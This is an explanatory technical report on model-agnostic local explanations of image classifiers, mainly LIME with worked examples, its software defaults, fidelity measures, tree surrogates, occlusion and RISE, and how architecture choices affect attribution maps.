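# Model-agnostic local explanations of image classifiers, and how a classifier's design changes the features it relies on

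## What is a local, model-agnostic explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "garbage truck". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. To produce a local, model-agnostic explanation, an analyst alters an image and records how the classifier's output changes. The explanation is local because it covers only the prediction for that image, not the program's general behaviour, and model-agnostic because the analyst needs no access to the inside of the program. The result is usually an attribution map, which scores each region of the image for its effect on the output. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust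 You?* as a way to explain any classifier. LIME hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the outputs.

### Pixels in, scores out

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network, now known as VGG, that takes a 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in the standard version of ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million labelled training photographs. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct category gets the highest score.

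The raw scores, or logits, can take any value. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of category i. If a picture of a cat and a dog on a sofa gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for sofa, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A category's probability can change even when its own logit does not. Suppose an analyst hides the dog, and the dog logit falls to −1 while the other two stay the same. The cat probability rises to 0.84, although the classifier's evidence for a cat has not changed. A map of probabilities would therefore show the dog as evidence against "cat", while a map of logits would not.

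Many image classifiers have public weights, but these are hard to interpret. Simonyan and Zisserman, for example, released their two best models to the public. Their networks have between 133 and 144 million weights, and no single one stands for whiskers or fur. A weight's contribution depends on the value that reaches it, which depends on the image and all the earlier layers. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that even with a simple linear model, a person cannot be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use "black box" for systems that hide their internal logic from the user. Here, the term covers any model that an analyst examines only through its inputs and outputs, even if its weights are public.

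### Five families of architecture

A network's architecture, or design, is the types, arrangement and sizes of its layers, as distinct from the weights it learns. For most of the 2010s the dominant design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map or channel, and the next layer applies its own filters to those grids.

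VGG is the simplest CNN family, a stack of 16 to 19 layers with weights, nearly all of which use 3×3-pixel filters. Inception networks use filters of several sizes in parallel. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a 22-layer version in which each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step to the same input and joins the results, so the next layer receives fine and coarse patterns together.

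He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) developed ResNet after finding that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, they report that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%) and also did worse on the training images. ResNet uses shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. The shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0% and made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers.

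Vision transformers (ViTs) split an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) use square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, self-attention then updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. A CNN's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same wherever it occurs, whereas a ViT has to learn most of this from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only after training on 14 to 300 million images.

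ConvNeXt is a CNN with a layout modelled on a transformer's. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built it by modifying a 50-layer ResNet step by step. They gave it 7×7 filters and an opening layer that cuts the image into patches, but no self-attention. Before changing the design, they retrained the original ResNet with a modern training recipe, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The design changes then raised it to 81.4%, before the final adjustments. The training recipe thus improved accuracy about as much as the redesign did, so differences between an old CNN and a recent transformer can't be attributed to architecture alone.

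### Normalisation, receptive fields and training

Most modern networks have normalisation layers between their filters to keep the numbers in a convenient range. These layers subtract a mean from each value, divide by a standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) shows that the common variants differ mainly in which values they average to get the mean. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets, averages each channel over all positions and a whole batch of training images. Layer normalisation, as the paper describes it for CNNs, averages over all channels and positions of a single image, and group normalisation averages over a subset of its channels. In a transformer, layer normalisation treats each token separately.

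The variants behave differently after training. Batch normalisation then uses fixed averages from the training set, so changing one corner of an image does not affect how the layer treats the rest. If a layer instead averages over the positions of the current image, greying out a corner changes the mean used to normalise every other position. In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small one-dimensional CNN to output the position of each point in a sequence of random noise. Without normalisation, it succeeded only near the two ends, within reach of its filters, but with normalisation over the sequence it succeeded, on average, along the whole length. This was a toy network, and image classifiers combine information from the entire image at the end anyway, so the size of the effect in practice is an open question. Networks with different normalisation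 layers can still have similar accuracy. Wu and He measured error rates of 23.6% for a ResNet with batch normalisation and 24.1% for the same design with group normalisation.

The receptive field of a unit in a network is the part of the image that can affect the unit's value. One 3×3 filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, two in succession cover 5 by 5, and three cover 7 by 7. In a vision transformer, every token can draw on the whole image from the first layer. The nominal size of the receptive field overstates what a CNN uses. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, because central pixels have many more paths to the output than pixels at the edge. In their simplest case, with n layers of equally weighted k×k filters, the standard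 deviation of that curve is √(n(k²−1)/12). For 24 layers of 3×3 filters, the standard deviation is 4 pixels, in a nominal field 49 pixels wide. With 96 layers, the nominal field is 193 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 8.

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general collection of images before adapting it to a specific task. Fine-tuning is the adaptation, which replaces the network's final layer with one for the new categories and continues training on the task's smaller dataset. Two classifiers for the same task may therefore retain features learned from quite different pretraining data.

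Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong classes carry information. For example, a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. To bring out such differences, they divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the cat picture become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. On a test with handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the large one. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that other variants also match the hidden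 layers of the two networks. Matching the teacher's outputs does not establish whether the student relies on the same parts of the image.

### One prediction, with or without access to the model

A global explanation would let a person follow a model's whole logic for every possible input. Nobody has one for a network with a hundred million weights, so a local explanation covers only the reasons for a single output. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature that matters for one image may not matter in general, and vice versa. If hiding the sofa in one photograph lowers the "cat" score, this shows only how the classifier treats that photograph. We would need to test many images to show that the classifier depends on sofas in general.

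Other local explanation methods use the model's internals. The standard example is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each, which is how much the score would change if the values in the map changed slightly. It averages these gradients over all positions to give each feature map a weight αₖ. The explanation is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of one backward pass, while methods that hide regions need many forward passes. But it requires access to the network's internals, and the network must have a convolutional layer.

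That requirement gets in the way of comparisons. The last convolutional feature maps of VGG form a grid of 14 by 14 cells, while those of ResNet form one of 7 by 7. A Grad-CAM map for ResNet is therefore coarser before either classifier's behaviour comes into it. A standard vision transformer has no convolutional layer near its output at all, and whoever wants a similar map for it must choose some other layer to stand in. A model-agnostic method avoids the problem, since it can present the same altered images to every classifier and process the answers in the same way. (The classifiers may still react differently to the alterations as such.)

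Ribeiro and colleagues wanted such methods partly to compare classifiers, because accuracy alone can mislead. In their text example, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94% of held-out examples, but the explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone choosing between this classifier and a slightly less accurate one would want to know that, whatever the internal design of either.

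### What "feature" means

In the literature, "feature" can mean a region of the image, such as the patch that contains the ear; a visual property, such as the texture of fur, the outline of a body or an overall colour; or an internal activation, the value of a unit inside the network, as in "feature map". In this report, a predictive feature is a region or property whose presence changes the classifier's output.

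The usual model-agnostic maps show only which regions of an image affect a classifier's output. They divide the image into pieces, often superpixels (connected groups of similar neighbouring pixels), and score each piece by how the output changes when it is hidden. Hiding a leopard's flank removes the spots, the colour and part of the outline all at once, so two classifiers can receive identical maps even if one responds to the spots and the other to the shape. The maps also miss some properties entirely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is everywhere, so the presence or absence of any one superpixel cannot explain the label. Agreement between two maps therefore shows at most that the classifiers depend on the same regions.

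### How far two maps agree

To go beyond visual impression, researchers compute the overlap between maps. Suppose that a photograph of a cat consists of six regions of equal size, and that a model-agnostic method gives them these scores for two classifiers:

| Region | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 4 |
| Ears | 4 | 5 |
| Back | 3 | 0 |
| Tail | 0 | 3 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 |

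The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. A cut-off first turns each map into a set of highlighted regions, and IoU is the area in both sets divided by the area in at least one. If the cut-off keeps the top three regions, the sets share two of four regions, the face and ears, and the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, here 4/6 = 0.67. Dice is never lower than IoU, and a Dice figure from one study must be converted before it can be compared with an IoU figure from another (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)). Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, and they work equally well for comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object.

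The IoU depends heavily on the cut-off. In the example, it is 1 with the top two regions and 0 with only the top region. Two random choices of three regions out of six have an average IoU of about 0.37, so 0.5 is only modestly above chance.

Correlation compares the full lists of scores, so it needs no cut-off. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the scores in the two maps rise and fall in proportion. For A and B it is 0.62, but part of that figure comes from the sofa and the wall, which neither classifier relies on. Over the four regions of the cat alone, the correlation drops to 0.29.

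Suppose A and B have different architectures but are equally accurate on a large set of test images. Studies have often found maps that differ in this way between designs. A may really depend on the back of the cat and B on the tail. But a second training run of A, from another random starting point, might also have shifted the score from back to tail. Or B's output may have fallen mainly because of the grey patch itself, rather than the loss of the tail. Anyone who wants to pick the safer classifier, or defend a decision one of them has made, needs to know which of these is the case.

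## How does LIME explain the classification of one image?

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a formula to a classifier's outputs. The formula has one weight for each region of the image, and these weights are the explanation. Understanding why two classifiers get different maps requires knowing what the weights measure, which depends on choices made at every step of the method.

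### From an image to a map

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure that explains one image and one category, say "cat", at a time:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, with any standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Draw a large number of random masks. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry per superpixel, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden.
3. Build the image that belongs to each mask by greying out the hidden superpixels, and record the probability of "cat" that the classifier returns for it.
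4. Give each masked image a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the mask, with non-zero weights for only a few superpixels.
6. Show the superpixels with the largest weights.

The masks give a second, coarser description of the image that doesn't depend on which features the classifier computes. The classifier receives only the masked pictures, and the formula in step 5 receives only the masks. LIME runs the classifier once for each mask. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network.

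### The objective

The formula in step 5 is the surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the classifier near one image. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

over a family G of simple models. Here f is the classifier's output for the category, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near the image, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues leave G open and mention decision trees and lists of rules as candidates. The choice is still open in recent work: *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) names linear models and decision trees as examples. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models in their own experiments. For an image with d superpixels, a linear surrogate is

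g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d

where m is the mask, mⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight, or coefficient, of that superpixel. The intercept w₀ is the predicted output for an image with everything hidden. (The paper's formula has no intercept, but the usual software fits one.) The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the masks drawn:

L = Σₘ π(m) · [f(xₘ) − g(m)]²

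where x is the original image and xₘ the image under mask m. The weights π come from an exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance from the original grows:

π(m) = exp(−D(x, xₘ)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. A small σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on lightly masked images, while a very large σ gives all masks about equal weight.

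The complexity term Ω(g) is zero if at most K superpixels have non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so an explanation can use no more than K superpixels. Finding the best K would mean trying every combination, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 60. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They first pick K superpixels with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. They then fit the weights of those K superpixels by weighted least squares.

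### A worked example with two superpixels

Suppose that a picture of a cat has only two superpixels, the head and the body. Classifier A gives "cat" a score of 0.9 only if both are visible, and classifier B gives 0.9 if either one is. Otherwise each gives 0.1. There are four possible masks:

| Visible | Output of A | Output of B | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
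| Head only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Body only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If we ignore the kernel for now and weight all four masks equally, the coefficient of the head is the average output with the head visible minus the average output with it hidden. For A this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and for B it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The body gets the same values by symmetry. The two maps are therefore identical, although A needs both parts of the cat (a logical AND) and B needs only one (a logical OR).

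With the kernel weights in the last column, the fit gives each superpixel a coefficient of 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B. The fit now depends mostly on how the output changes when one superpixel is removed from the intact image. That removal lowers A's output by 0.8 and does not lower B's.

A linear formula adds up separate contributions and has no term for "only together" or "either will do", so it spreads such effects over the individual superpixels in a way that depends on the kernel. With equal weights, a coefficient measures the average effect of a superpixel over all combinations of the others. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient approaches the effect of hiding that superpixel alone. Both measures are valid, but they support different conclusions. In the narrow limit, both of B's coefficients are zero, and a reader might conclude that B ignores the head and the body, even though they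 are the only parts of the image it uses.

This affects comparisons between architectures. If one network recognises a cat from any of several parts and another needs all of them, the first may get a pale map and the second a vivid one, even though both use the same regions. Whether this difference appears depends on σ.

### What the software does differently

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the paper's first author, also wrote a Python package called lime. Its image module differs from the paper at nearly every step, as shown by the copy of the code on uithub, a site that displays software repositories as text.

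| Step | Paper | Default in the lime package |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position |
| Hidden superpixels | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Masks | Draw the number of visible superpixels at random, then draw which ones | Toss a fair coin for each superpixel |
| Distance | Euclidean distance for images | Cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones |
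| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²), with no fixed σ | exp(−D²/2σ²), with σ = 0.25 |
| Number of masks | 5,000 in a timing example, 15,000 in experiments on text | 1,000 |
| Surrogate | Lasso to choose K superpixels, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Display | Positive superpixels among K = 10 | The five largest positive weights |

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them slightly but does not set any to zero. LIME therefore limits the explanation's complexity by displaying only some of the features, rather than by fitting a model that uses only a few.

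The cosine distance is 1 − √v, where v is the share of superpixels that are visible. With the default width, a mask that shows 90% of the superpixels gets a weight of 0.98, one that shows half gets 0.50, and one that shows a tenth gets 0.02. The weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden, so a mask that hides the cat's face gets the same weight as one that hides an equal number of superpixels of wall.

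Tossing a coin for each superpixel has a larger effect, because with many superpixels nearly every mask hides roughly half of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. With 60 coin tosses, a mask leaves at least three quarters of the superpixels visible about once in 15,000 draws, compared with about one in four under the original LIME paper's scheme. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, point out that almost none of the sampled images are then close to the original, so the samples under-represent the local behaviour that LIME is meant to describe. In one of their examples, a hyena photograph, the weights became small and nearly uniform as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200.

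In the cat example with just two superpixels, the package's default kernel gives a weight of 0.50 to masks that hide one of them and 0.0003 to the mask that hides both. Ignoring the small ridge penalty, the head and body each get a coefficient of 0.80 for A and almost zero for B. If the head and body are instead two of 60 superpixels, and the other 58 are irrelevant to both classifiers, nearly all masks have similar weights, and the coefficients are about 0.41 for A and 0.39 for B. The explanation no longer separates AND from OR, although the kernel width is the same.

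Other implementations of LIME have different settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same package, has a default kernel width of 25 and draws 5,000 masks. Since the cosine distance cannot exceed 1 here, that width would give every mask a weight above 0.999, so all masks would count almost equally. The version documented by DEEL uses Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and 150 masks. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* lists 50 superpixels, a grey background and 1,000 masks as defaults for images. According to the documentation of ELI5, another library with its own variant, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Two LIME maps from different publications are therefore comparable only if their settings match.

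### The guitar and the Labrador

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how Google's Inception network classified a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They set K to 10 and made a map for each of these categories, greying out everything except the superpixels with positive weights. The map for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which they took as the reason the network mistook the acoustic guitar for an electric one. They concluded that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its first choice was wrong, because it showed that the network was not behaving unreasonably.

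The example shows that LIME can separate the evidence for different objects in one picture, but it explains the mistake less well. A positive weight on the fretboard means that the probability of "electric guitar" tends to be higher when the fretboard is visible. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so this weight does not establish why the network gave "electric guitar" a higher probability than "acoustic guitar". An analyst would have to compare the weights of the same superpixels for both categories to explain that. The judgement that the highlighted regions are sensible rests on what a person finds natural and does not test whether the linear formula fits the network.

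Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. One is that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Whether hidden superpixels are filled with their own mean colour or with grey, the map would not lead a reader to think of the tone. With the mean colour, the masked images stay sepia, the output hardly changes, and all weights are close to zero. With grey, the output may fall as more of the image disappears, and the weight then spreads over the entire picture.

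The other limit is that a faithful linear surrogate may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the masked images to estimate how faithful the surrogate is, then reporting the estimate to the user or using it to choose between families of surrogate. They left choosing between families to future work because linear explanations had worked well for several classifiers in their experiments.

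### What the weights converge to

LIME's masks are random, so its weights vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for any classifier with bounded outputs, the weights concentrate around fixed values when the number of masks is large. These values depend only on the classifier, the image and the settings. The proof applies to the image procedure in the lime package, but without the ridge penalty. It covers ordinary image classifiers because they output probabilities, which are bounded.

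The number of masks that the theorem requires for a given precision grows with d⁷ · exp(4/σ²), where d is the number of superpixels. For 100 superpixels and the default width, this factor alone is about 6 × 10⁴¹, so the theorem does not show that 1,000 masks are enough. LIME usually stabilizes with far fewer masks than this worst-case bound, but how many it needs has to be found by experiment.

Garreau and Mardaoui also derived a formula for the limit values. It becomes simple when the kernel is very wide:

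wⱼ = 2 · (E[f | superpixel j visible] − E[f])

E[f] is the average output over all random masks, and the first term is the average over the masks that leave superpixel j visible. Because each superpixel is visible half of the time, the coefficient equals the average output with j visible minus the average with j hidden, which gives the coefficients of 0.4 in the cat example. A relevant superpixel can therefore get a weight near zero if its replacement colour looks much like the original, because hiding it then changes the output little.

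The explanation is therefore linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, its limit weights are the sum of the weights for each. Suppose a system averages the probabilities of a ResNet and a ViT. With the same superpixels and settings, its LIME map is the average of their two maps, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the ridge penalty. Similarly, the difference between the two maps explains the difference between the two outputs, so an analyst can look directly for the regions on which the two architectures disagree. The property applies to whichever output the analyst explains, probabilities or logits.

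Garreau and Mardaoui checked whether the weights make sense by applying the theory to simple functions for which the right answer is known. One was a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. They considered greyscale images with black as the replacement colour. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of those superpixels gets about 1/2^(p−1) and the rest get about 0. Five runs with 1,000 masks each on an image of a handwritten digit gave weights close to these predictions.

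So the right superpixels stand out, but the size of their weights is harder to interpret. If a shape crosses five superpixels, each gets a weight of only 1/16, or about 0.06, even though hiding any one of them would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is true even if one of the five contains only a sliver of the shape. The shape detector is an AND, which needs all five superpixels, but a detector that needs just one of the five would also give each a weight of 1/16, by the same formula. A low weight can therefore mean that a region matters little, that it matters only in combination with many others, or that many others can replace it.

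Garreau and Mardaoui also considered functions that are linear in the pixels. If the function multiplies each pixel u by a constant λᵤ, the weight LIME gives a superpixel is the sum of λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ) over its pixels, where xᵤ is the pixel's value and x̄ᵤ is its replacement. This holds for every kernel width. It also links LIME to a method that uses a network's internals.

That method, integrated gradients, uses gradients of the output like Grad-CAM, but with respect to the pixels instead of the feature maps. The gradient at the original image alone is unreliable because it can be close to zero when the network is very confident. Integrated gradients therefore fades the image into a baseline picture, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its original and baseline values. If a classifier is smooth enough for a linear approximation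 along this path, the formula for linear functions applies, and LIME's weight for a superpixel should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images from each of two collections. They took the five superpixels with the largest positive weights under each method and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets. Sets chosen at random would have an index of about 0.05.

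| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| VGG-like, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

For the simplest network, the two methods choose almost the same superpixels. For InceptionV3, they share two or three out of five, and the superpixels that differ are often close to each other. The weights differ considerably even where the selected superpixels overlap. Garreau and Mardaoui attribute the decline in agreement to the complexity of the models. The images also became larger and more varied between the two halves of the table, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.43 may not come from the networks alone. The link between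 the methods does not hold for classifiers that are not smooth. For example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero while its LIME weights need not be.

These results show that LIME's weights are well defined and have sensible values in simple cases, but not that the weights describe a modern network well. The weights' accuracy for any particular image depends on how closely the linear formula matches the network's outputs.

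### Fidelity

Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's predictions to the classifier's outputs on the masked images. The usual measure is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σₘ π(m) · [f(xₘ) − g(m)]² / Σₘ π(m) · [f(xₘ) − f̄]²

where f̄ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

In the cat example with equal weights, R² is 0.67 for both classifiers, which suggests that the linear formula misses something but doesn't identify what. With the kernel weights from the table, R² is 0.87 for A and 0.30 for B. B's pale map is therefore a poor summary of how B behaves, and weak evidence that B relies less on the cat than A does. The surrogate's prediction for the original image is another quick check. With equal weights, B's surrogate predicts a score of 1.1 for the unmasked cat, which is impossible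 for a probability.

The lime package computes both numbers for every explanation. But the function that highlights regions of the picture returns only the picture and the mask, as the code on uithub shows, so readers learn the fidelity only if the analyst reports it separately. Readers of a LIME map should ask for the fidelity, and when two classifiers are compared, they should ask for the value for each.

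A high R² is necessary for a reliable explanation but does not guarantee one. The package calculates R² on the same masks it used to fit the surrogate, which inflates the score. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, ordinary least squares would reach an average R² of about 0.06 on pure noise. With 150 masks, it would reach about 0.4. Testing the surrogate on fresh masks removes this inflation. Fidelity on images with half of their superpixels hidden is also weak evidence of fidelity on images close to the original. Finally, a surrogate can be perfectly faithful to a classifier that is reacting to the grey patches themselves, because fidelity measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on masked images, not why the classifier produces them.

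Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, though on text. They trained two kinds of classifier that people can read, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to label product reviews as positive or negative. Each classifier used at most ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of classifier and on two sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The same problem arose with classifier B, but here LIME's use of random combinations helped. The experiment did not test whether LIME gave the words the right weights or showed how they worked together. Words are also easier to remove than parts of a photograph, so the 90% figure does not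 apply to images.

### Trees instead of weights

If the linear formula is the problem, another surrogate can replace it, such as a regression tree, which predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no conditions on the superpixels. For classifier A, the tree would predict 0.9 if the head and body are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. For classifier B, it would predict 0.9 if the head is visible; if not, it would predict 0.9 if the body is visible and 0.1 if it isn't. Each tree reproduces all four of its classifier's outputs exactly, so together they show that A needs both parts to be visible for a high output, while B needs only one.

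*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) describes Tree-LIME, which keeps LIME's superpixels and masks but fits trees of increasing depth and returns the shallowest one whose error is within a set limit. Tree depth serves as the complexity Ω. *FAT Forensics* (2019), a paper on a Python toolbox, compares tree and linear surrogates on the two-moons data, a standard artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The tree followed the class boundary more closely than the linear model did. This was a single example with two input features, far fewer than in an image with 60 superpixels.

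*LIMEtree* (Sokol, 2020) fits one tree to several categories at once. LIME fits a separate formula to each category, and the resulting maps can be hard to reconcile. Sokol's example is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments, for which the classifier gave "tennis ball" a probability of over 99%. Separate LIME maps for "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" left it unclear how the classifier told the breeds apart. The tree gave nested conditions, which a list of weights cannot express. The first condition was whether the segment with most of the ball was visible. When it was hidden, the prediction was golden retriever if a particular segment of the dog's face was visible and Labrador if it was not. When the ball segment was visible, "tennis ball" remained the most likely category, but Labrador was almost as likely if the neighbouring segment with the ball's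 white stripe was hidden.

Sokol also proves that a tree can reach perfect fidelity if it has one leaf, or end point, for every possible mask. That takes 256 leaves for eight segments and more than 10¹⁸ for 60 superpixels, and a complete tree is only a table of the classifier's outputs. A smaller tree can be exact for a limited set of masks. For each leaf, the analyst finds the image with the fewest hidden segments that leads to it, runs the classifier on that image, and stores the result in the leaf. The tree's conditions are then correct for these images but may be wrong for other masks that end in the same leaf. Sokol therefore recommends that users merge the automatic segments by hand into a few meaningful parts. Merging by hand is practical for studying one picture closely, but less so for comparing several architectures over thousands of images.

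Trees also lose their advantage when an analyst turns them back into a map. A superpixel's importance is usually the total reduction in squared error from the splits on it. In the tree for A, with all four masks counting equally, the first split could be on either the head or the body, because both reduce the error equally. If it is on the head, the head gets a third of the total importance and the body gets two thirds. If it is on the body, the shares are reversed. The linear surrogate gives the two parts equal weight. An analyst has to read a tree's conditions to see that A needs both parts or that B needs only one.

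## What other methods explain a classifier using only its inputs and outputs?

LIME's weights describe how much each region of an image contributes to the output. Occlusion, multi-scale pixel masking, RISE and Kernel SHAP also score every region, but they use different masks or average differently. Anchors, structured attention graphs and ReX instead search for a part of the image that is enough to produce the classification by itself.

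### Occlusion and multi-scale pixel masking

In occlusion, the analyst slides a blank square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position:

S(j) = f(x) − f(x with square j hidden)

A high score means the classifier relied on what was under the square, given that everything else was visible. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their own method with occlusion. For occlusion, they used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 model calls (runs of the classifier on an altered image).

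The result depends on the size of the square. A small square may hide too little to change the output, while a large one can't show which of the things under it mattered. Multi-scale pixel masking therefore averages over several sizes. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, centred squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel u, set the covered pixels to zero, and took the mean drop:

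S(u) = ⅓ · Σₛ [f(x) − f(x with the s×s square around u hidden)]

A 224-by-224-pixel image requires 150,528 calls to the classifier. Running 60 trained models took about two hours per image, so the comparison of architectures used only one trained version of each. For display, each map was rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a classifier whose output barely changes can have as vivid a map as one whose output drops sharply.

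Both methods hide one area at a time, so they miss evidence that another part of the image can replace, unless one square covers both parts. LIME with a very narrow kernel also misses replaceable evidence.

### RISE

RISE (short for "randomized input sampling for explanation") hides random combinations of areas, as LIME does, but fits no surrogate. For each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues toss a fair coin for every cell of a 7×7 grid, enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, and crop it at a random offset. They multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden areas to zero. The score of pixel u is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

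S(u) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1] ≈ Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u) / (N · E[M(u)])

Here M is a random mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and N is the number of masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly this average only if we ignore the smooth transitions, which make some pixels partly visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a 16-layer VGG and 8,000 for a 50-layer ResNet. In one of their examples, the ResNet detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

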